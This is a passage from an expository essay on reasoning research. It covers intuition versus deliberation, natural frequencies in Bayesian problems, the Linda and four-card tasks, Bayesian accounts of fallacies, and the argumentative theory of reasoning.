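| Conflict, tempting answer much stronger | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Wrong answer at once, with some doubt |
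| Conflict, similar strengths | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Deliberation |
| Conflict, right answer much stronger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Right answer at once |

The second row would explain why people who err are less confident than they are on a control problem but still don't stop to think. Once deliberation starts, it changes the strengths of the intuitions. For example, a person may suppress one intuition or find an argument for the other. They stop deliberating when U falls below the threshold. The argument they find may support the wrong answer, so deliberation doesn't guarantee a correct one.

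On this model, people of higher ability may also do better on conflict problems because they have practised the principles so thoroughly that the right answer is their stronger intuition from the start. Hu, Leppänen and Franco (2025) offer some support in *Intuition in Decision Making*. They asked 122 people to accept or reject 200 gambles, and found that those with high scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test chose better and relied more on intuition. However, they inferred reliance on intuition from how far a person seemed to lean towards accepting or rejecting before weighing the amounts, and such a lean could have other causes.

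De Neys describes the model as unfinished. Its formula gives two very weak intuitions the same uncertainty as two very strong ones. He suggests correcting this by multiplying the uncertainty by both strengths, but then a lone intuition would never cause any uncertainty, because the other strength is zero, and he wants a weak lone intuition to prompt deliberation. He also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that practice creates these intuitions, although training studies are promising. Until researchers can measure the strength of intuitions separately from the answers people give, they can fit the model to almost any result.

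### One process or two

Single-process theorists doubt that intuition and deliberation differ in kind. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, for example, argued in 2011 that people follow rules in both. On this view, deliberation is more of the same process, with more time and effort. De Neys's model is compatible with either position, since people with only one process must still decide how long to use it.

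Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested the single-process view with 128 people. Each made 60 choices between two stocks, based on the forecasts of four experts whose past accuracy was on display. In one of the choices, an expert who had been right 87% of the time favoured stock A, while experts with records of 76% and 60% favoured stock B. The fourth expert liked both. If the experts' errors are independent, the odds that A is the better stock are

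(0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ [(0.76 ÷ 0.24) × (0.60 ÷ 0.40)] ≈ 1.4.

A person who counted the experts would therefore choose the wrong stock, while take-the-best gives the right one.

Forst and Glöckner told 67 of the participants to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and 61 to take their time and reflect. They then compared several models of how people combine the forecasts. In their network model, every expert and every stock has a level of activation. A favourable forecast raises a stock's level, and as that level rises, it raises the levels of the experts who favour the stock. Each stock's activation also lowers the other's. Once the levels settle, the person chooses the stock with the higher one. If the model is right, people should take longer to decide when the network is slow to settle, and be more confident when the final levels are further apart.

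| | Intuitive group | Deliberate group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 5.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| Choices matching the calculated answer | 87% | 91% |
| People whom the network model fitted best | 63% | 54% |

The deliberate group made better choices, but the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. The network model also predicted decision times and confidence better in the deliberate group, although its predictions should have been worse if that group had switched to step-by-step reasoning. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), a follow-up with 249 people, compared people with different reflection scores instead of giving them different instructions. People with higher scores chose better, but the same network model best explained the choices of both high and low scorers.

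Defenders of the two-process view can reply that these tasks hardly required deliberation as Evans and Stanovich define it. The experts' forecasts were all on the screen, so people had little to keep in working memory and no tempting answer to resist. People who took four more seconds may only have rechecked their first impression. The sample was also too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized shift in strategies.

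Forst and Glöckner concede that their results don't show that intuition and deliberation are identical in general, and that tasks requiring sequential or effortful thought may involve a different process. In an eye-tracking study they cite, by Nina Horstmann and colleagues, people told to deliberate looked at the information much as people deciding intuitively did, except that they double-checked more. People told to calculate weighted sums showed a different pattern, with unusually long fixations. So there may be a second kind of process that people seldom use when told to "take your time".

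The two-process view therefore explains wrong answers better than right ones. People often give a wrong intuitive answer and leave it uncorrected, though deliberation sometimes corrects it, as it did for at least 20 people in the bat-and-ball pilot. But many people who solve conflict problems seem to have the right answer from the start, and some who fail have doubts they don't act on. The claim that only deliberation can produce the right answer is probably false for many of the standard problems. It remains plausible for unpractised calculations such as 220 × 30, where most people have to work through the steps.

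Calculations like these could also show whether intuition and deliberation differ in degree or in kind. Researchers could vary the number of steps in a problem and record answers, times and confidence when people are told to answer intuitively and when they are told to deliberate. The two would differ in kind if deliberate answers took longer with each added step while intuitive ones did not, and if no single model could predict both on new problems. If one network predicted both after only gradual changes to its settings, the difference would be one of degree.

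## Do the errors fade when the task is familiar?

Conflict problems present statistics and rules in forms that most people rarely meet outside school. Defenders of the ecological view expect people to do much better when the same problem comes in a more familiar form. So do evolutionary psychologists, who explain the mind by the problems human ancestors had to solve. This expectation can be consistent with the research on biases. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, point out that looking for a form that improves people's reasoning makes sense only if they reason badly when problems come in other forms.

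People have done better on the screening test, the Linda problem and the four-card task when researchers presented the problems differently. The new form may be one that people evolved to handle, one they have practiced, or one that just makes the structure of the problem easier to see.

### Counts instead of probabilities

Picture 1,000 of the women in the screening problem. Ten have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. The share of positive results that are correct is therefore

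8 ÷ (8 + 95) ≈ 0.078.

The original percentages (1%, 80% and 9.6%) lead to the same answer, but only after several multiplications with awkward decimals.

Psychologists call the counts in the easier version natural frequencies. They all come from one group of cases and keep that group's proportions. The 8 is small because cancer is rare, so anyone who compares it with 95 has already allowed for the base rate. This doesn't work with counts taken from separate groups. Suppose the problem says that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 women without it. Dividing 800 by 896 gives 89%, which is badly wrong because these counts don't show how few women have cancer.

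Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that natural frequencies also suit the way the mind evolved. People learned from events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages. A doctor in a society without writing could remember 8 patients who had both a symptom and the disease, and 95 who had only the symptom, and use those two counts to estimate whether the next patient with the symptom has the disease. People who make errors with percentages may still be able to reason about probability, just as a pocket calculator that fails on Roman numerals can still multiply.

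The participants were 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem. An answer counted as correct only if the number was exact and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 46% of the answers right when the problems used natural frequencies and 16% when they used probabilities. A shorter version combined some of the figures in advance, for instance by giving the total number of positive tests. This raised the score for probabilities to 28%, so part of the difficulty comes from the number of steps.

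The advantage of natural frequencies also held for medical students (*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*) and managers (*Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*). McDowell and Jacobs presented a meta-analysis of 90 effects from 30 papers in 2016 (*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*) and published it in full in 2017. The last two rows show its average results, as reported by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*.

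| Correct answers | Probabilities or percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, standard version | 16% | 46% |
| Salzburg students, shorter version | 28% | 50% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Meta-analysis, with visual aids | 26% | 47% |

### Why most people still fail

The meta-analysis shows a large improvement, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies alone. That is hard to reconcile with *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, which denies that people generally fail to reason in the Bayesian way. In the paper's most striking example, only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could interpret a positive mammogram from probabilities, but 87% could after a course on translating them into natural frequencies. The result is valuable for medicine, but the doctors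 had been trained, so it doesn't show that people reason this way without instruction.

Some people fail because they don't use the counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants converted the counts to probabilities and then failed at the harder calculation. The participants may have done this because school had taught them to expect probabilities.

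Some people can't tell from a problem's text what to calculate. In *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024) ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults in the UK. With the wording used in earlier research, only 1% to 4% solved medical problems stated in natural frequencies, no clear improvement on problems stated in probabilities. The researchers then rewrote the problems. In one about a prenatal test, they replaced "12 of every 15 such women" with a sentence that named both groups, and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women". Between 10% and 28% of people solved the rewritten problems. When the researchers asked for only the arithmetic, 87% got it right.

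Clear wording alone wasn't enough. In one experiment, 23% of people solved a clearly worded problem when it used natural frequencies, but only 4% solved it when it used percentages that applied to separate groups. People seem to need both a simple calculation and wording that makes clear what to calculate.

### Evolved for counting?

If the mind has an evolved ability to handle counts, natural frequencies should help because they are counts. The main rival explanation, the nested-sets account, is that they help because they let people see which groups are part of others. If so, other kinds of numbers should help just as much when they make the same structure clear.

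In 2001 Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested this with chances that concerned a single person. In the cancer example, a woman would have 10 chances in 1,000 of having the disease, and in 8 of those 10 she would test positive. People did about as well with such chances as with counts. They may have read the chances as counts, but that can't explain the results of a later study by Jeffrey Starns and colleagues, who taught people to compare the lengths of bars, which involves no counting. According to Fenwick and colleagues, this sometimes worked as well as teaching Bayes' theorem.

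Counts can also make a problem harder. Stegmüller and colleagues asked people for the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive. In three of the five layouts they tried, people did better with probabilities, because the probability version already showed the answer, while the counts still had to be combined. Since the advantage of counts disappears when they require more steps, it seems to come from easier arithmetic. McDowell and Jacobs also found that counts helped less when both versions included visual aids or figures combined in advance.

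None of these tests used counts that people had gathered themselves, as the doctor without writing would have done. Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower came closer in 1988. Their participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned after each guess whether the patient had a rare disease or a common one. Kahneman and Tversky cited the study as evidence that people neglect base rates even after such experience. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer objected that Gluck and Bower themselves had described the base rates as "not ignored, only underused". In more recent studies, people have often done well after seeing a series of representative cases. But seeing many cases also gives people practice, so their success doesn't show that the ability evolved.

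Clearer structure therefore best explains the improvement on the screening problem, but practice also matters. In a study of South Korean medical students by Kim and colleagues, natural frequencies helped beginners more, while students who already knew the formula often did at least as well with it.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by teaching beginners for several weeks, half with counts and half with percentages. Each person would then solve new problems in both forms, with the same wording and number of steps. If only practice matters, each group should do best in the form it learned. If counts suit an evolved ability, both groups should do better with counts. If only the structure matters, neither form should have an advantage.

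### Linda among a hundred women

Gigerenzer also applied counts to the Linda problem. He asked how many of 100 people who fit her description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. Most people no longer made the conjunction error. He argued that representativeness couldn't explain this, because switching from probabilities to counts doesn't change how closely Linda resembles a feminist bank teller.

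Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had discovered the effect themselves. For their 1983 article, they had asked people to estimate figures for men in a health survey. When people estimated percentages, 65% of them gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When people estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made this error, and reversing the order of the questions reduced it to 11%. Kahneman and Tversky thought the counts helped people notice that one group was part of the other.

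If they were right, counts should help much less when people can't compare the groups. Kahneman and Tversky asked students at Stanford about 1,000 women like Linda. Of the 36 students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Two other groups, of 33 and 31 students, each estimated only one of these numbers. Those asked about feminist bank tellers gave higher estimates than those asked about bank tellers.

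Gigerenzer replied that none of these students had contradicted themselves, since none had answered both questions. Kahneman and Tversky compared this objection to rejecting a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs. Gigerenzer was right that the result doesn't show incoherence in any one person. But it does show that resemblance affects people's estimates of counts, and he had argued that it didn't.

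### A joint test by opponents

Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, suspected that the word "and" was causing the apparent error. A company that invites "clients and suppliers" to a party is inviting both groups, not only the clients who are also suppliers. Someone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" the same way counts both groups together, and is right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone.

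Hertwig and Kahneman agreed on a series of experiments to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*). Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can't refer to the two groups combined, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

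In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people, following a plan registered in advance. Each person saw only one of the descriptions. The table gives the average estimates of how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description.

| Description | 2001, experiment 1 | 2001, experiment 2 | 2001, experiment 3 | Replication |
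|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

The second experiment supported Hertwig, because the new phrase removed almost all of the effect. The other two original experiments supported Kahneman, but they also included questions about other groups, which may have encouraged people to make comparisons. The replication left out these questions, as the second experiment had, yet estimates for feminist bank tellers were still about twice as high as those for bank tellers. The wording of "and" made no difference. This is good evidence against Hertwig's explanation of the Linda problem.

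The results were different for a second character, James, a rebellious college drop-out from an artistic family. People estimated how many men like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. The 2001 results had been mixed. In the replication, the average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for Republican artists with either wording, so there was no conjunction effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James was a weaker stereotype. People thought 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 in 100 men like James were artists. The conjunction effect evidently depends on the description, even when people estimate counts.

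In the Linda problem, then, counts help by making the presentation clearer. People who consider both groups can more easily see that one contains the other. The experiment that tests this separately varies whether people give counts or probabilities and whether they see one description or both. If people had an evolved ability to handle counts, counts should help even those who see only one description, but the Stanford study and the replication suggest that they don't. Other researchers have reduced conjunction errors while still asking for probabilities, by making it clear which group the question is about.

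### Catching under-age drinkers

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox presented Wason's four-card task as a police check on a bar in Florida. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose "beer" and "16", whereas fewer than one person in ten solves Wason's original task.

The students knew the drinking law, so familiarity might explain their success. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tested this in 1985 with a postal rule that sealed envelopes must carry a more expensive stamp. Students in Hong Kong, where such a rule had existed, did better than students in Michigan, who had no experience of one. But when the experimenters explained that sealed letters counted as personal mail and cost more to send, the Michigan students did about as well, which suggests that knowing a rule's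 purpose can replace experience of the rule.

Cheng and Holyoak concluded that people learn from everyday life a general way of reasoning about permission, where a person must meet a condition before doing something. They supported this with a rule that had no story: "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P". About 60% of people solved that version, compared with about 20% for an ordinary abstract rule.

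The evolutionary psychologist Leda Cosmides offered a narrower explanation in 1989. People who keep helping those who never repay them lose out, so she argued that natural selection had given humans a specialised ability to detect cheats. She invented a tribe in which a man who eats cassava root, a prized food, must have a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters of her students solved this version, although none of them could have seen the rule before.

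Cosmides then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, then he eats cassava root." Logically, people should check the men with tattoos and the men not eating cassava. Most of them chose the men without tattoos and the men eating cassava, who might be taking a benefit they hadn't earned. This is strong evidence that they weren't applying the logic of "if" and "then". It is weaker evidence against Cheng and Holyoak's theory, because eating cassava also requires permission.

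Ken Manktelow and David Over found a rule that was harder for Cosmides to explain, which was that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves. People solved this version easily, although someone who forgets the gloves isn't cheating anybody. Cosmides and her colleagues responded that humans have a separate ability for avoiding danger. In 2002, Valerie Stone and colleagues supported this claim with evidence from a patient whose brain damage had impaired his reasoning about social exchange much more than his reasoning about precautions. However, that is only one patient, and a theory becomes hard to refute if it adds a new ability for each result that doesn't fit.

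### A different question

The social version may also be easier because it is a different task. In Wason's task, people have to find out whether a rule is true. In the bar version, the rule stays in force even if a 16-year-old is drinking beer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this difference could explain the improvement without any special ability to detect cheats. People who do well on the bar version are deciding whom to check, which most of them have done in some form since childhood.

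In 1992, Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug gave people the same rule but different reasons for checking it. The rule was that anyone who stays overnight in a mountain hut must bring firewood. When people played a guard looking for hikers who broke the rule, 89% chose the right cards. When they played a visitor who wanted to know whether the rule existed, 53% did. Looking for cheats made a large difference, but even without it people did far better than on Wason's task.

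Nira Liberman and Yechiel Klar argued in 1996 that the guard's version was also clearer about what would count as a violation. When they made the versions equally clear on such points, the advantage of looking for cheats disappeared.

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto had already shown that making the task clearer could greatly improve performance without any social rule. On their relevance account, people choose the cards that seem most informative for the least effort. They described a machine that prints a number on one side of a card and a letter on the other. It had been printing the wrong letter behind the number 6, and a repairman claimed that every 6 now had an E on the back. The story drew attention to cards with a 6 and some other letter, which would prove him wrong. More than half of the participants solved this version, even though the rule was about numbers and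 letters, as in Wason's task, and did not involve permission or cheating.

Clearer presentation therefore explains much of the improvement on the four-card task, and practice with everyday rules probably explains some of the rest. The best remaining evidence for cheater detection comes from an experiment that Cosmides, Clark Barrett and John Tooby published in 2010. They kept the same rule about which school a child may attend, but varied what possible rule-breakers stood to gain and whether they would break the rule on purpose. People found violations less often when the rule-breakers had nothing to gain or would break the rule by mistake. A general habit of checking permissions wouldn't explain this difference. The relevance account might, because people have less reason to look for harmless mistakes.

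To decide between these explanations, experimenters could keep the rule and the question the same, describe the forbidden case equally clearly in every version, and pay people equally for finding each kind of violation. If people still found more cheats than innocent rule-breakers, they would seem to have a specialised ability to detect cheats.

That would not show that the ability evolved. Skilled readers have a brain area that specialises in written words, yet writing is too recent for it to have evolved for reading. Tests in other cultures don't settle the question either. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, chose the cards that could reveal a cheat about as often as American students did, but people in every society get practice with sharing and broken promises. A training study would be more informative. People could spend months looking for a kind of violation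 their ancestors never faced, such as a breach of an artificial code. If they came to find those violations as easily as they find cheats, while still missing similar violations of other rules, that would show that practice alone could produce such an ability.

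## Are fallacies of argument really errors?

The Linda problem and the screening test have answers that anyone can check with a little arithmetic, but arguments about politics, medicine or whom to trust seldom do. Textbooks offer lists of named fallacies for judging these arguments, and some of the fallacies go back to Aristotle. An appeal to authority supports a claim by citing an expert who believes it. An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim. An argument from ignorance draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. People argue in these ways every day, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether doing so is an error.

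### The textbook definition

*Fallacies as Cognitive Virtues* (Gabbay and Woods, 2009) describes the traditional view of a fallacy as a mistake that is attractive, universal and incorrigible. That is, it looks like good reasoning, people in general are inclined to make it, and they tend to keep making it after someone has pointed it out. If this view is right, the named fallacies are systematic errors, like neglecting base rates.

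In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin complained that textbooks kept repeating the same list of fallacies without any real theory of what was wrong with the arguments on it. He said they defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not. That definition doesn't fit the list. Someone who begs the question assumes what they set out to prove, as in "she is honest, because she says so and she never lies". The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is valid, but it is useless as proof. An appeal to authority is invalid, since experts can be wrong, but it doesn't seem valid to most people who take a doctor's advice, because few of them think that doctors are never wrong.

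Hamblin's history was less sound than his criticism. According to *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory* (Hinton and Wagemans, 2025), Hans Hansen showed in 2002 that many earlier writers had not defined fallacies by validity.

### The same argument, strong and weak

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford judge these arguments by probability instead of validity. They call an argument strong if it should make a person much more confident of its conclusion. They calculate the new confidence with Bayes' rule, as in the screening test.

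Take the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. This is an argument from ignorance. Suppose that a person starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that the drug is harmful. Suppose also that the tests would reveal a real side effect 90% of the time, and would give a false alarm for 5% of safe drugs. A safe drug then passes with a probability of 0.95 and a harmful one with a probability of 0.10, so

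P(safe | no side effect found) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90.

Now suppose that the tests would reveal a real side effect only 20% of the time. A harmful drug passes with a probability of 0.80, and the answer falls to

(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54.

The second person has learned almost nothing, although the argument has the same words and logical form. The table also includes the corresponding positive argument, that a drug is harmful because a test found a side effect.

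| Confidence in the conclusion | Tests catch 90% of side effects | Tests catch 20% of side effects |
|---|---|---|
| "None found, so it is safe" | 90% | 54% |
| "One found, so it is harmful" | 95% | 80% |

The positive argument is stronger in both columns. From a starting point of 0.5, this happens whenever the tests are better at clearing safe drugs than at catching harmful ones. Hahn and Oaksford think many clinical and psychological tests are like that.

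More evidence can make up for poor tests. If ten independent tests of the weaker kind all found no harm, confidence in the drug's safety would rise to about 85%. Confidence also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure the drug was harmful would be only about 51% confident of its safety after a clean result from the better tests.

A favourite textbook example of a fallacy is the argument that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, attribute its weakness to its content. Nobody has a good way of detecting ghosts, so we should expect a lack of disproof whether or not they exist. Most people also start out thinking that ghosts probably don't exist. Slippery slope arguments, which oppose a step because of where it might lead, also vary in strength. A warning that legal cannabis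 will lead to more heroin use is stronger than a warning that it will lead to more reggae, even if both outcomes are equally likely, because heroin does more harm.

The Bayesian account can't by itself show that a conspiracy theorist's starting beliefs are foolish, because Bayes' rule can be applied to whatever probabilities a person starts with. It also explains little about what is wrong with winning an argument by threatening the other person. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst defined fallacies as violations of the rules of a fair discussion. Their definition covers threats, but it can't explain why one argument from ignorance is stronger than another in the same discussion. Hahn and Oaksford accept that we need both Bayesian rules and rules for fair discussion.

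### What people find convincing

People seem to notice what matters on this account. In the first experiment in Oaksford and Hahn's (2004) *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, participants found an argument more convincing when it rested on 50 tests rather than one, and found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones.

The number of tests is hard to overlook, so Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, varied the source of the evidence instead. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, then rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

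| What differed between the dialogues | Average ratings |
|---|---|
| A more or a less reliable source, such as a research body or passers-by on television | 5.58 and 3.21 |
| Positive or negative evidence | 4.53 and 4.27 |
| A listener who was "fairly convinced" or only "sort of believed" the claim | 4.47 and 4.32 |

All three differences were in the predicted direction, but only the first was large. That first difference is also relevant to appeals to authority, because people gave much more weight to a source that was likely to know.

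The ghost argument has an odder structure, because it infers that something exists from a lack of evidence against it. Hahn and colleagues point out that even this can be reasonable. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied yet, that means little, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In a second experiment, 72 students judged arguments of this kind on four topics. They gave an average rating of 6.16 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the library catalogue didn't say otherwise. The more ordinary inference, that the book was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as there, got only 4.0.

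The Cardiff experiments show only that people's confidence moves in the right direction. A rating of 5.58 is not a probability, so nobody can say whether it was too high. These results are therefore compatible with the finding that even doctors fail at Bayes' rule on the screening test, which requires people to work out a probability.

### The strict-or-loose dilemma

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, conclude that it is a mistake to think of fallacies as recognisable types of bad argument. They present theorists with a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork, in which a strictly defined fallacy hardly ever occurs in real life and a loosely defined one includes many good arguments.

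Their first example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the inference that one event caused another because it came first. On the strict definition, a person concludes from the order of events alone that A must have caused B. Hardly anyone does this. Even people who believe a homeopathic pill cured their cold don't believe it caused everything else that happened afterward. On the loose definition, the person concludes only that A probably caused B, which is often sensible. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating wild mushrooms has good reason to blame the mushrooms. The reason is weaker if they are prone to airsickness and their plane has just taken off. The strength of the inference depends on how likely they were to feel sick anyway, which is not part of the argument's form.

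The same goes for ad hominem arguments. If a drug company pays a researcher, that is a reason to check her results more carefully. Courts let lawyers question witnesses about their interests for the same reason. The pay doesn't prove her results false, and few people would say that it does.

Boudry and colleagues compare two arguments from ignorance, which treat a lack of evidence for a claim as a reason to doubt it. Sceptics doubt "recovered memories" of satanic cults that murdered babies because nobody has found bodies or a wave of missing infants. Creationists doubt evolution because many intermediate fossils are missing. The sceptics' argument is stronger because murders on that scale would have left traces, whereas fossils form so rarely that there would be gaps even if evolution happened.

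Some readers flatly denied that real fallacies are rare. In *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”* (2018), Boudry reports that the sceptic Steven Novella told him he needed to get out more. Boudry's own evidence is mostly his experience as a teacher. His students thought they saw fallacies everywhere in newspapers and debates, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies when examined more closely. Neither man's experience settles how common fallacies are, which would take a random sample of real arguments and judges who had agreed beforehand on what counts as a fallacy.

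Aikin (2016), in *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory*, concedes that very few real arguments match the textbook forms, but thinks the names of fallacies are still useful. He compares them with "negligence", a word that covers many different acts and has no sharp boundary, but still picks out something to object to. Someone accused of ad hominem has to explain why the other person's character is relevant, and may turn out to have no answer. However, the names can also end a discussion they were meant to improve. Aikin admits that students who learn only fallacies can only respond to their relatives' arguments by calling out "ad hominem".

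Hinton and Wagemans propose separating description from judgement. An analyst would first identify the type of argument in neutral terms, then test it against standards for its reasoning, its language and the way the speaker uses it. This seems sensible, but it means accepting most of Boudry and colleagues' case, because an argument's type no longer shows that it is bad.

Boudry, in *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, accepts an important exception to their claim that strictly defined fallacies are rare. The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. Suppose that one innocent person in 10,000 would match a blood trace, and that anyone in a city of a million could have left it. About 100 innocent people would match as well as the culprit. A matching suspect with no other evidence against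 them is therefore about 99% likely to be innocent, but a prosecutor who commits the fallacy would put the probability at one in 10,000. People make the same mistake on the screening test. Some fallacies are therefore both exactly definable and common, but they are errors of probability rather than the fallacies with Latin names.

### Who recognises a weak argument

Careful thinkers are especially likely to reject the named fallacies, which we would not expect if these were simply good arguments that philosophers had misjudged. In an online study in the winter of 2020–21, 1,325 Finns rated 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power on a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). People who did well on a test of scientific reasoning, or who were more willing to change their minds when the evidence changed,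 gave the fallacies lower ratings.

People's opinions predicted how they rated fallacies better than their thinking skills did. On average, they rated fallacies on their own side 2.63 and fallacies on the other side 1.98. Within each topic, attitudes explained about 21% of the differences in ratings, and a combined measure of analytic thinking and scientific reasoning explained about 7%. But people who scored higher on this measure gave lower ratings to weak arguments, especially those for their own side (a correlation of −.39, compared with −.11 for the other side), so they were not just better at defending what they already believed.

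The researchers had decided which arguments were fallacies, with advice from a philosopher, so the ratings don't show that the arguments were all bad. One of them was that cannabis should be legal because many users of harder drugs would then switch to it, a factual claim that might be true. The main analysis also left out the 20 strong arguments in the questionnaire, so a person who rated every argument harshly would have seemed good at spotting fallacies. People found slippery slopes (2.67) and arguments from ignorance (2.61) hardest to reject, and Hahn and Oaksford had singled out both types as sometimes strong.

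Careful thinkers may not need to deliberate to see that an argument is weak. In one experiment, 58 Finns used a computer mouse to classify arguments as strong or weak. When they chose wrongly, the cursor tended to drift towards the right answer first. Telling people to go by their first impressions made them quicker but not significantly less accurate, although they made so few errors that a small effect would have been hard to detect. These results fit De Neys's view that the right answer can come by intuition, but the evidence is mixed. In *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen tested 249 people, who made more errors when an argument's strength conflicted with their beliefs. In those cases, right and wrong answers hardly differed in speed or mouse movements.

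### Reasoning as a social skill

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that we should expect some one-sidedness from a mind that works well, so the Finns' leniency towards their own side may not be the defect it appears to be. On their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved to find reasons that will persuade other people and to evaluate the reasons others give. Speakers need the first skill when listeners don't simply trust them, and listeners need the second to avoid being misled.

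Someone who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against their view, so they should search mainly for reasons in favour. They can also start with a weak reason, because waiting for the other person to object takes less effort than foreseeing every objection. On this theory, one-sidedness is therefore a design feature. It does harm mainly when people reason alone or with others who agree with them, because nobody raises objections.

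Macpherson and Stanovich found in 2007 that people who liked to think, or were open-minded, listed arguments for and against their own opinions just as unevenly as other people did. This suggests that a lack of mental effort isn't what makes people one-sided.

Wason's number task is a more doubtful example of one-sidedness. Most of his students tried cases they expected to fit, but Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that this is often a good way to test a rule.

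The theory predicts that people will do much better on hard problems when they can argue about them. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this with the four-card selection task in 1998. Only 9% of students who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six. The groups did more than adopt the answer of a member who already had it. If each person has a 9% chance of solving the task, the chance that a group of five includes at least one solver is

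1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38,

and for a group of six it is about 0.43. Discussion must have helped some groups to find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether groups adopt the answer of their most confident member. They gave individuals written arguments against their answers, with no sign of how confident the writer was. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched from right to wrong.

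In 2016 Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested whether people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their reasons. They then evaluated answers and reasons that supposedly came from someone else, but one set was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

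These participants may have rejected their own argument partly out of loyalty to a different answer, which the experimenters had led them to believe was theirs. But they were more likely to reject the argument when it had supported a wrong answer, so they could evidently see the flaw once they had a reason to look for it.

### Doubts about the argumentative theory

Groups do best on problems with a provable answer. Once someone explains why the 7 card matters, the others can check the explanation. Arguments about immigration or euthanasia can't be checked this way, and the Finnish study shows that people judge them partly by which side they support. Mercier and Sperber can accept this, since their theory predicts that people scrutinize welcome conclusions less. But the finding means that listeners are less reliable judges than the card task suggests, and that a group whose members already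 agree may only become more certain.

Another problem with the design is that a speaker who can't foresee obvious objections is not a very good persuader. Leaving the objections to the listener works when friends talk, because there is time to try again. But in front of a crowd or a judge, a speaker who opens with a weak argument may lose their credibility.

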